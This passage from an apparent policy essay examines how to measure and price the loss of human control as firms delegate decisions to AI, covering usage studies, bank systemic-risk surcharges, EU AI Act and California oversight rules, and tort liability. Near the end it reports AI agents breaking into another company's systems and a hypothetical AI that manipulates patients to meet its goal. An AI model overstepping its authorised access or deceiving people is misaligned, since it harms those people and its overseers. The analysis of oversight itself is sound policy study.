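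The next edition shows why such figures would make a poor tax base. Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from February 2026 and found that automation had fallen sharply in the API data. PPC Land, a marketing news site, attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified, and businesses had probably not taken their decisions back. Anthropic's report suggests how the classification could have changed. Its coding agent, Claude Code, made up much of the traffic by then, and it splits a job into smaller calls that the classifier labels as separate tasks. If a tax depended on this measure, a firm could lower its bill by reorganising its software.

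Claude's autonomy also varies by product. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) rated it on a five-point scale and found it 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in its chat and office products. About two thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more when doing the same kind of work. The median chat or office conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that did so contained a single human prompt.

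Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closest to measuring who makes the decisions. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, such as what to build, and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. But the study excludes sessions that run without a user present, which make up a substantial share of activity and are probably where people decide least.

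Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 individual actions by AI agents, systems that can use tools such as email or a company database. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. Involvement fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for complex ones. Anthropic treats the involvement figures as upper bounds because its classifier sometimes detected a human where there was none. But Anthropic has only the usage records and can't see reviews that happen later inside a customer's own systems, so only the customer knows who acted on the result. It also can't reliably link separate requests into one piece of work.

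Anthropic's records of its own staff avoid that problem. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that AI agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked in August 2026. Agents' hours had overtaken employees' only in March (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*). Even for non-technical employees, reading everything their agents produced would take about half the working week. These figures suggest that people are losing track of the work. But agents spent 80% of session time waiting for a person, which suggests that the company still depends heavily on its staff. A charge based on hours would account for the possible loss of oversight but not for this dependence.

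Surveys of other firms are harder to interpret. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that 55% of AI uses at the firms surveyed involved some automated decision-making and only 2% were fully autonomous. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* says regulators are now updating the survey. According to CIO Dive, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed AI agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, which is about 58% of firms. This doesn't imply a jump from 2%, because the 2% is a share of uses and requires full autonomy, while a firm could count towards the 58% with a single agent that has some freedom to act.

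More detailed surveys are small. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) collected 306 valid responses and 20 in-depth interviews, but only 35 answers about how many people used the agents.

### Assistance or displacement?

Better surveys would not settle how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, which Kulveit and colleagues list as an unsolved question. Counting delegated tasks can give the wrong answer. In Anthropic's coding data, a novice's instruction typically led to about five actions by Claude, and an expert's to about twelve. The experts delegated more because they knew what to ask for, and their sessions succeeded more often.

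Approval counts are just as ambiguous. New Claude Code users let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they seem to have stopped checking every step and started watching for trouble. A regulator who counted only approvals would conclude that they were giving up control. Approvals can also overstate control, as when a loan officer approves every application individually but no longer knows how to assess one.

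The standard in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* is whether people keep the means to change course, which would distinguish the expert programmer from the loan officer. The paper rates this ability from 0 to 1 but does not specify how influence is distributed among people or which decisions they can still contest, so an auditor could not yet apply the scale.

An auditor could test for part of the erosion of human control by asking a firm to run a department without AI for a week and recording what went wrong. The drill would measure whether the firm can take the work back, which would help show whether the erosion is reversible. It would be expensive, and firms could prepare for it by keeping a few trained people for that week. Asking workers is cheaper but less reliable. In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 users, those who delegated most reported learning as much as everyone else, but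 Anthropic notes that skills can erode while people report learning more.

A regulator would also need to know roughly when people can no longer recover their influence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control might shrink too subtly for anyone to notice until people have already given up authority. It calls for a formal framework that defines gradual disempowerment, even if it covers only military AI, and suggests that methods like time-series forecasting might then detect it early.

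A charge can be set even if nobody knows how many firms must automate before the public is harmed. In the invented example of ten thousand firms, each firm automated one department and the public lost $500,000 a year for each, or $5 billion a year in all. Suppose instead that the public loses nothing until the number of firms that have automated reaches a threshold, and then loses the whole $5 billion a year. If the threshold is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10,000, each firm that automates has a one-in-10,000 chance of triggering the loss. The expected harm per firm is $5 billion ÷ 10,000 = $500,000 a year, the same as before.

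If research then placed the threshold between 6,001 and 8,000 firms, the first 6,000 should pay nothing and the next 2,000 an average of $2.5 million each. A uniform charge of $500,000 would have discouraged harmless automation by the first group and been far too low for the second. The $5 billion figure is still invented.

### How regulators charge banks for systemic risk

Bank regulators have priced a collective danger without estimating its cost in dollars. When a very large bank fails, much of the cost falls on people who never dealt with it, as happened after Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of regulators, responded by scoring each large bank's importance to the financial system.

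The score has five categories of equal weight: size, connections with other financial firms, how hard the bank's services would be to replace, complexity, and activity across borders. For each indicator, regulators divide the bank's amount by the total for a sample of the world's largest banks. Leaving aside a cap on one category,

score = 10,000 × the bank's average share across the five categories.

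A bank with shares of 4%, 3%, 2%, 3% and 3% has an average share of 3%, which gives it a score of 300. Banks that score 130 or more must raise extra capital, meaning money from shareholders that can absorb losses. The requirement starts at 1% of the bank's assets, weighted by risk, and rises in steps to 3.5%. At a score of 300 it is 1.5%, so a bank with $1 trillion of weighted assets needs another $15 billion.

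The US Federal Reserve justified its own capital surcharge in 2015 on the principle that a bank whose failure would do twice as much damage as another's should be half as likely to fail. The regulator can then estimate from records of past bank losses how much capital would achieve that. It needs to know only how the damage from one failure compares with the damage from another.

Some banks changed their business in response. JPMorgan Chase told shareholders that in 2015 it had cut nearly $200 billion of a type of deposit that raised its score, and that its surcharge under the stricter American rules would fall from 4.5% to 3.5%. The evidence across banks is mixed. *Does Regulation Only Bite the Less Profitable?* (Goel, Lewrick and Mathur, 2021) compared banks subject to the rules with similar banks that were not. Among the banks subject to the rules, only the less profitable ones reduced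 their systemic importance, while the more profitable ones kept growing in step with the exempt banks. If AI follows the same pattern, the firms that gain most from automation would pay the charge and keep automating.

Banks also learned to time their activity around the measurement. *How Do U.S. Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Their Capital Surcharges?* (Berry, Khan and Rezende, 2020) found that American banks cut their derivatives in the fourth quarter, just before the year-end figures that determine the score. In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year instead. Banks did this even though the scoring covers only about thirty banks, all with audited accounts and under constant supervision.

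A regulator of AI delegation would start with much less information than bank regulators have. Banks must report every figure used in the score, in money and under common definitions, while firms have no agreed unit for a delegated decision. Regulators can also study past bank failures, but nobody has a record of societies that lost control to AI. The lack of such a record is a problem for insurers too.

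A charge copied from the Basel formula would also miss industry-wide growth in AI decision-making, because a bank's Basel score depends on its share of a total. If every firm doubled the number of decisions it gave to AI, no firm's share or charge would change, although the public would have lost much more influence. The American rules partly avoid this by comparing each bank with a fixed total from earlier years. The Basel charge also rises in steps, which weakens the incentive to lower a score, since a bank pays the same rate at 240 as at 320.

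The method may suit AI suppliers better than the firms that use AI, because there are far fewer suppliers and their market shares are easier to measure. In the Bank of England's survey of financial firms, the three most common companies accounted for 44% of the AI model suppliers named. A surcharge on the largest suppliers could put a price on the economy's dependence on a few companies. But like a token tax, it would charge as much for AI that helps loan officers as for AI that replaces them.

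## Does a legal duty of human oversight put a price on removing people?

Lawmakers can require human oversight of AI without estimating what the influence people lose is worth. The firm must keep and pay someone who can oversee its AI. If the wage bill for oversight grows with each decision the firm hands over to AI, it works somewhat like a tax on removing people, although nobody has set a rate.

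### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets detailed human oversight duties for *high-risk systems*. These are AI systems for uses that the Act lists as subject to its strictest ordinary duties, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. The Act divides the oversight duties between the *provider*, which develops the system or puts its name on it, and the *deployer*, which uses it.

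Article 14 binds providers. They must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what overseers must be able to do. For a loan officer who supervises a bank's credit-scoring system, the list means roughly this:

- **Understand and monitor.** The officer knows what the system does well and badly, and can notice when something goes wrong, such as a sudden run of refusals from one town.
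- **Stay aware of automation bias.** This is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. The clause requires awareness of the tendency, which is easier to provide than resistance to it.
- **Interpret.** The officer can read a score correctly, with whatever tools are available for explaining it.
- **Override.** The officer can decide not to use the system in a particular case, or can disregard or reverse its output.
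- **Stop.** The officer can halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

All of this applies "as appropriate and proportionate". The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them in or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Article 14 sets a number of overseers only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match from these systems before anyone acts on it, though there are exceptions for police, border and asylum work. The article does not set a minimum time for a review or require a person to look at any particular share of decisions.

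The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out deployers' own duties. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before using it on those workers. But deployers may organise their own resources as they choose when they carry out the oversight measures the provider specifies, so a bank could have one officer oversee 50 decisions a day or 2,000. The provider has little reason to specify demanding measures, because a system that needs many overseers is harder to sell.

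According to the compliance site Agent Liability EU, breaches of Article 14 fall in the Act's second tier of fines, which reaches €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Breaches of Article 26 fall in the same tier. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two figures. Since July 2026 this has also applied to "small mid-caps", which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as firms with fewer than 750 staff and limited turnover or assets. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would risk a fine of at most €3 million.

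### A later start and a long exemption

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days earlier. The new dates in the Official Journal are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. According to the regulation's preamble, the delay was needed because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions.

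Older systems may stay exempt for much longer. If a provider lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date, later units of the same type and model are exempt until the design changes significantly. A bank could therefore buy a credit-scoring system in 2029 that was first sold in November 2027, and neither the bank nor the provider would have to meet the Act's oversight duties. The bank would still be subject to the EU's data protection law, which limits some fully automated decisions. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption gives private firms a reason to automate early and to avoid redesigns, including those that would make oversight easier.

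The European Union loosened two related rules at the same time. The Commission may now limit requirements such as those in Article 14 for some products whose own safety laws protect people equally well. Firms must still help their staff understand AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires overseers to be competent.

### California's rule on automated firing

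California took a narrower approach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025, partly over what he called its "overly broad restrictions", according to HR Dive. On 30 September 2026 he signed SB 947, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. It is the first law of its kind in the United States, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.

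As enacted, *SB 947* (GovBuddy, 2026) bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. An employer that relies *primarily* on the system must have a person corroborate the decision and must tell the worker so in writing. The law doesn't define "primarily", so an employer that treats an AI score as one of several considerations may not have to provide any review.

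Lawmakers weakened the review as the bill advanced. An early California Legislature analysis describes an "independent investigation" by a person whenever AI output assisted in a firing. A later California Legislature analysis describes the same investigation, but only for employers that rely primarily on AI. The final text requires corroboration instead of an investigation, and the reviewer may use the same data as the system. A manager could confirm a warehouse worker's low productivity score by looking at the scanner log that produced it.

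Employment lawyers expect more than that. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) tells employers that a manager will need to go through evaluations, personnel files, work samples, peer reviews and interviews. The law says only that a reviewer *may* use these. Going through all of them could add several hours of a manager's time to each firing.

The penalty is $500 per violation, so unlike the EU's maximum fine, the total rises with every unlawful decision. If one violation in twenty led to a penalty, skipping a review would cost an employer $25 on average, less than most managers earn in an hour. Other provisions add to the risk. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or didn't rely primarily on the system. The state's Labor Commissioner can also seek remedies such as reinstatement.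 But successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that lawmakers removed a provision letting workers sue for damages themselves, so enforcement will depend mostly on public officials.

### What a review costs

Suppose an overseer costs €40 an hour. A six-minute review then costs €40 × 6/60 = €4 per decision. If the overseer glances at the application and clicks "approve" after ten seconds, the review costs €40 × 10/3,600, or about €0.11. The table applies these invented figures to a bank with 100,000 loan applications a year, where a loan officer working without AI would spend 45 minutes on each.

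| Arrangement | Cost per application | Cost per year | Human hours per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer decides without AI | €30.00 | €3,000,000 | 75,000 |
| Six-minute review of every decision | €4.00 | €400,000 | 10,000 |
| Six-minute review of one decision in twenty | €0.20 | €20,000 | 500 |
| Ten-second click on every decision | €0.11 | €11,000 | 280 |

Reviewing every decision is a marginal charge, since the bank pays another €4 for each application it hands to AI. Each firm pays for its own overseers, so nobody has to divide a collective harm among firms. But if the AI itself costs almost nothing, a six-minute review only cuts the bank's saving from €30 to €26 per application, and the bank still automates. The review would have to take nearly as long as the original job to stop the bank from automating.

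A modest charge matters more when some tasks are harder to automate than others. In the worked example of the layoff trap, firms automated 65% of their tasks. A review costing about 13% of the wage, like the bank's six minutes, would cut that share to about 52%. The ten-second click would leave it at about 65%.

An oversight duty also differs from a tax in where the firm's money goes. A government can use tax revenue to retrain displaced workers, whereas under an oversight duty the firm pays for a reviewer's time. That time is worth something only if the reviewer catches errors or keeps a useful skill, rather than just clicking to approve.

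How much oversight costs a firm therefore depends mostly on what counts as a review, and in Europe technical standards will largely settle that. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a firm that follows a suitable harmonised standard can be presumed to comply with the Act. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft standard on oversight published in August by the German standards body DIN, covers continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert and review after the event. It also covers testing for automation bias and cases where it is technically impossible for a person to intervene in time. Public comment on the draft closed on 7 October, according to DIN. The Spanish AI supervisor AESIA also offers a guide, but it has no legal force.

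*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) predicts that the authorities' tests will range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that the bank has a stop button and that its officers attended a course, but needs an experiment to find out whether the officers reverse bad decisions. If passing the checklist is enough to comply, the bank has little reason to pay for oversight beyond an officer's click.

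### Do overseers catch errors?

Researchers doubted the value of human overseers well before the AI Act. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the person nearest to an automated system often takes the blame for its failure, despite having little control over the system. She compared this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

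Uber's fatal crash in 2018 shows how this can happen. According to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, long enough for its operator's attention to lapse, and it alerted her 0.2 seconds before the impact. Prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. When blame shifts to an employee in this way, an oversight rule can lower what a firm pays for automation, because the employee bears some of the consequences of failure.

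In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect. He warned that a nominal overseer can make a faulty system look acceptable, and proposed requiring agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it.

Later experiments have mostly supported Green. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI that either discriminated or was programmed to be fair. In a summary of the experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues report that overseers followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions but not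 bias by nationality. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

These professionals followed the AI's advice in only 55% of cases, but they were no more likely to depart from it when it was discriminatory. A regulator who judged oversight by how often people override the AI would have thought the oversight was working well. Discrimination may be hard to spot partly because it shows up across many files, while an overseer usually looks at one at a time.

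HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants deferred much more. In each of four rounds, 528 people chose three of five job candidates to interview. Four of the five candidates had equal credentials, and details such as names signalled their race. Participants had no AI advice in the first round, then received simulated advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. They chose candidates of different races at equal rates without AI or with neutral advice, but with biased advice they chose the group the AI favoured up to 90% of the time. Bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of their own unconscious associations. No real jobs were at stake, so the 90% may overstate how readily a professional recruiter would defer.

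Both experiments concern discrimination, and overseers may find other errors, such as a misread income figure, easier to spot. People may also do better when they have a reason to. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) attributes much of people's overreliance on AI to incentives, because those who gain little from checking tend to accept the output even when their own judgement would be better. Bonuses that varied with the situation improved the joint performance of people and AI, but also increased mental load, so participants completed fewer tasks. The bonuses could also lead people to reject the AI when it was clearly better.

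Incentives aren't the only obstacle. For example, a bonus wouldn't help a loan officer whose manager questions every reversal. The EU's data protection supervisor examines common beliefs about oversight, including that overseers have the authority to decide, have workable ways to override a system, and are helped by explanations of its output. It considers many of these beliefs too optimistic (EDPS, 2025).

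### Why attention costs more as AI improves

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon (2025), of the Wharton School, found that paying people to oversee AI attentively can become more expensive as the AI gets better, because an overseer who skips the check is usually right anyway. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox, as Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports.

Suppose a proper check costs the overseer €4 worth of effort and catches 90% of the AI's errors. The bank can't see the effort, so it pays a bonus, B, whenever the final decision turns out to be correct. If the AI errs at a rate ε, checking raises the chance of a correct decision by 0.9ε. The overseer gains 0.9εB on average from checking, and will check only if this is at least €4. The bonus must therefore be at least

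B = 4/(0.9ε).

The bonus is €44 at an error rate of 10%, €444 at 1% and €4,444 at 0.1%. The bank pays it on nearly every application, since nearly every decision is correct. Even €44 is more than the €30 it would cost for a loan officer to do the whole job without AI. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any effort at all grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection.

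In *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), workers decide how much effort to put in based partly on how good they think the AI is, and they can misjudge it. A better AI therefore doesn't necessarily lead to better joint decisions.

The bank could avoid the paradox by planting known errors in 5% of the files and paying a bonus only when the overseer catches one, rather than paying for accuracy. Airports use a similar method, projecting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. The bonus would have to be 4/(0.9 × 0.05), or about €89, but the bank would pay it on only 4.5% of files, which averages €4 per file. That cost stays the same however good the AI becomes. The method works only if overseers can't tell planted errors from real ones, and it can't prepare them for mistakes that nobody has thought of.

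Even with a scheme like this, the bank has less reason to pay for oversight as its AI improves. If the AI errs in one case in ten, a €4 check pays for itself when the average error costs the bank more than €44. If it errs in one case in a thousand, the average error must cost more than €4,444. When the AI is good, the legal duty therefore becomes the main reason to keep overseers, and the bank will look for the cheapest way to satisfy it.

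### Can every system pass while people lose control?

Human oversight under Article 14 is meant to reduce the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from each particular system. Suppose every lender in Europe automates as the bank did and pays for genuine six-minute reviews. Each system has a stop button and a trained overseer, and no applicant suffers discrimination. All the lenders comply, but the human time spent deciding who gets a loan has fallen by 87%. Article 14 does not require anyone to add up that loss across lenders.

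The duty doesn't cover some of the influence that people lose. In the earlier example of ten thousand firms, screening job applicants and scoring people for credit are high-risk uses, but choosing suppliers isn't. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

A regulator could argue for a wider reading. The Act's first article, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes democracy and the rule of law among the fundamental rights that the Act protects, and the regulator could argue that replacing most human decision-makers in an industry threatens both. But an overseer at one bank has no power over the systems at other banks, so more careful oversight at each bank would do little to limit the total number of people replaced across the industry.

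The overseer's powers are also narrower than the control people could lose. A loan officer can reverse a refusal but can't change the bank's lending policy. Article 14 falls short of the standard in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* because it guarantees control over outputs but not over objectives or rules.

The stop button has a similar limit. The provider must ensure that the system can be stopped safely, but the bank doesn't have to be able to lend without the system. Once the bank has no one who can assess applications, pressing the button stops its lending, and an overseer would hesitate to do that over a questionable pattern in the scores.

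### How oversight could still slow the erosion

The best argument for the duty is that it makes people legally necessary even when AI could do the work without them, which would preserve some of the influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose. A bank that may not run its credit-scoring system without competent overseers still needs them, however good the AI is. The 10,000 hours of review in the example amount to about six full-time jobs, compared with about 45 before. If those six overseers refused to work, they could still stop the bank from lending lawfully. They could also report a policy they thought illegal. Article 26 requires employers to tell workers' representatives before using high-risk AI in the workplace, which gives unions an issue to organise around.

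This bargaining power depends on the work being hard to do. The bank could within a day replace six people who only click "approve", but it would need longer to replace six who can assess a loan. The bargaining power also depends on lawmakers keeping the rule. The 2026 postponement and the narrowing of California's bill suggest that they will relax an oversight duty when compliance looks expensive, and the overseers will seem more wasteful as AI improves. But the AI Act allows member states to give workers stronger protection, so a country that valued these jobs could go further than Article 14.

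Keeping people skilled is more demanding than keeping them employed. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models how much practice people need if they are to remain able to work without AI. In the basic version, they learn from working on cases that the AI gets wrong, and they forget when they leave cases to the AI. If π is the AI's failure rate, φ the speed of learning and γ the speed of forgetting, the share of cases that people must work on to keep their skill constant is

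share = γ/(φπ + γ).

Suppose people learn ten times as fast as they forget (φ = 10γ). If an AI fails in 10% of cases, they must work on half of all cases. If it fails in 1%, they must work on 91%, and if it fails in 0.1%, on 99%. People must work on more cases as the AI becomes more reliable, which *The Institutional Window* calls the reliability paradox. The paper estimates that radiologists would have to read more than nine scans in ten without decisive help from AI.

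Those figures assume that people learn nothing from cases the AI gets right. The model can relax this assumption by letting people learn a fraction κ of what they would learn from a failure. *The Institutional Window* notes that the paradox survives for any κ below 1, but it can become much milder. With κ = 0.2 and the other values unchanged, the required share is 26% when the AI fails in 10% of cases and 32% when it fails in 1%, and it never exceeds a third. A loan officer who assesses an application alone and then finds that the AI agrees has surely had some practice, so a figure above 90% seems too pessimistic for many jobs, though nobody has measured κ for loan officers.

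If a case that people work on without AI costs the full €30, having them handle 91% of applications this way would cost the bank an average of €27 per application, nearly all of what it hoped to save. Having them handle a third would cost an average of €10, still two and a half times the cost of the six-minute review. The bank would also be training officers whom its rivals could hire, so it has little reason to do this voluntarily. A regulator might argue that overseers can't have the "necessary competence" in Article 26 without regular unaided practice. But neither Article 14 nor SB 947 expressly requires people to work on any cases without AI.

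## Can liability rules charge firms for harm that no single firm caused?

Liability lets a bank decide how to run its AI but makes it pay for the damage it causes, whereas an oversight duty sets out in advance how the bank must run it. Because liability gives each firm a reason to work out how best to prevent damage, lawmakers don't need to know how themselves. Most claims for such damage fall under tort law, the part of civil law that lets an injured person recover money from whoever wrongfully caused the injury, for example by driving carelessly or selling a dangerous product.

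### How liability prices harm

Suppose a company runs delivery robots, and each robot has a 5% chance a year of causing an accident that costs the victim €100,000. If the company has to pay, each robot costs it €5,000 a year in expected damages. Better brakes cost €1,000 a year and cut the risk to 2%, which saves €3,000, so the company buys them. A second camera would cost another €1,500 a year and cut the risk to 1%, which saves only €1,000, so the company does without it. Both choices are also right for society, since the brakes prevent more damage than they cost and the camera would not.

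This works only if victims usually receive compensation. If only one in four does, the brakes save the company €750, so it won't buy them.

The legal standard also affects whether a firm has a financial reason to limit its fleet. Under *negligence*, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under *strict liability* it pays for the damage however careful it was. A company that has fitted the brakes has probably taken reasonable care, so under negligence it pays nothing for the remaining 2% risk and can double its fleet at no extra legal cost. Under strict liability, every additional robot costs it €2,000 a year. The law professor Gabriel Weil makes the same point about driving in *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024). When deciding negligence, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people.

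Control erosion grows with the number of decisions that firms hand to AI, however carefully they do it. A negligence rule would therefore miss most of it, because it holds firms liable only when they are careless. Only strict liability could charge firms for each additional decision they hand over.

### Would control erosion support a claim?

A negligence claim in the United States generally has five elements, which Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) set out in a study of mock jurors. The table applies them to Jake Moffatt's claim against Air Canada and to a citizen's claim against one of the ten thousand firms in the earlier example.

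| Element | Moffatt | The citizen |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The airline owed its customer reasonable care | The firm has no dealings with the citizen |
| Breach | The airline didn't make sure its chatbot was accurate | The AI system works |
| Factual cause | He relied on the chatbot's answer | The other 9,999 firms would have automated anyway |
| Close enough connection | The airline could easily foresee his loss | The loss depends on thousands of other firms' choices |
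| Damage | The difference in fares | About one cent of lost influence a year |

A legislature could create the missing duty, but breach would still be hard to prove. Courts judge care partly by what similar firms do, so automation looks more reasonable as more firms adopt it. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) points out that even for ordinary accidents, it is hard to say what reasonable care requires because there are no agreed standards for developing and using AI.

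Causation is a smaller obstacle than the table indicates. If each firm that automates costs every citizen one cent, that firm has caused that loss. Causation is harder to show if the harm occurs only once, say, 7,000 firms have automated. If all 10,000 do so, the harm would have occurred without any one of them. US tort law addresses this problem in cases with few parties. The American Law Institute's *Restatement*, an influential summary of the law, gives the example of three people who lean on a parked car until it rolls off a cliff. Each is a cause, even though any two would have been enough. But the *Restatement* also excuses anyone whose contribution was trivial, and that would probably include one firm in 10,000.

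The claim fails most clearly on damage. Courts compensate people for injuries, damaged property and some financial losses, but not for having less say over how their society works, so the claim would still fail if courts relaxed every other element. Weil, who wants much wider liability for AI, accepts that liability is poorly suited to structural harms. He notes that nobody could bring a tort suit over AI systems that interfere in an election or spread misinformation.

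### The law in December 2026

The European Union is about to widen liability for AI considerably. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that firms put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Member states have until that date to adopt national laws, and some will be late. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

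The directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for damage from defective products, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer can also be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to provide a security update while it still controls the software.

Victims often can't inspect an AI system, so the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes it easier for them to prove their case. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses, or if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect, or its link to the damage, if the claimant shows that it is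 likely. The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions.

These rules would help someone injured by a household robot, but they do little for someone wrongly refused a loan by a bank's AI. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the loss or corruption of data. Under its preamble, purely financial loss and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves. JPMorgan, for example, leaves its clients to bear the losses its AI agent causes, and ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that the directive covers harm to people but not lost money.

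Two further features make the directive a poor fit for control erosion. A claimant must show a defect, and an AI system that makes good decisions has none. Most claims also expire ten years after the product went on sale, while control erosion could take decades to become obvious.

The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have filled part of the gap. It would have helped people suing a firm for fault under national law, in some cases by letting courts presume that the fault had led to the AI's harmful output. National law would have decided which types of damage counted, so the directive could have covered some financial losses and discrimination. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

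Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in a debate in October 2026, while the centre-right said the AI Act was enough. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has also called the Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents. Reviving the directive would help more individuals sue, but not a citizen whose only loss is a smaller share of influence, because national laws don't treat that as damage.

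American law is more favourable to AI companies. Nguyen and colleagues note that no US jurisdiction has enacted strict liability for AI products. According to Haykel, courts have usually treated stand-alone software as a service, which keeps it outside product liability and leaves negligence as the main basis for a claim. Weil thinks a developer that runs the standard safety tests would probably not be liable if someone got around its safeguards and ran a huge scam.

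Courts may soon have to decide a harder case. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible, according to a Reuters report cited in Porcaro (2026), *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*. OpenAI now faces a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and its rival Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). Porcaro argues that American tort law already has a suitable rule, strict liability for unusually dangerous activities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

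Other proposals would limit liability. The RISE Act, a 2025 US Senate bill, would protect developers from claims over errors their systems make when used by licensed professionals such as doctors, provided the developers publish detailed documentation. The professional would be liable instead. California's SB 813, also from 2025, would give developers a legal defence if a private body had certified their safety practices. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal rules, warns that existing protections written for military equipment can also cover AI companies, even for risks they should have foreseen.

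Colorado adopted a compromise in a law that takes effect in January 2027. When someone sues over discrimination in a decision that AI materially influenced, the court will divide fault between the developer and the firm that used the system. This helps attribute the harm to each firm, but only after someone has suffered discrimination.

### Charging for catastrophes before they happen

Weil's proposal deals with disasters too large for any firm to pay for. He would make AI developers strictly liable, as people who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger already are. Courts would add *punitive damages*, which go beyond the victim's loss, when an accident shows that the same system could have caused a catastrophe.

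Weil gives the example of an AI system that recruits patients for a drug trial. It struggles to find volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. The drug company pays the patients for their injuries. But the accident also shows that the system deceives people to reach its goals, and a more capable one might have waited for a chance to do something far worse. Weil would make those responsible pay for that risk as well.

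The extra payment for each accident is

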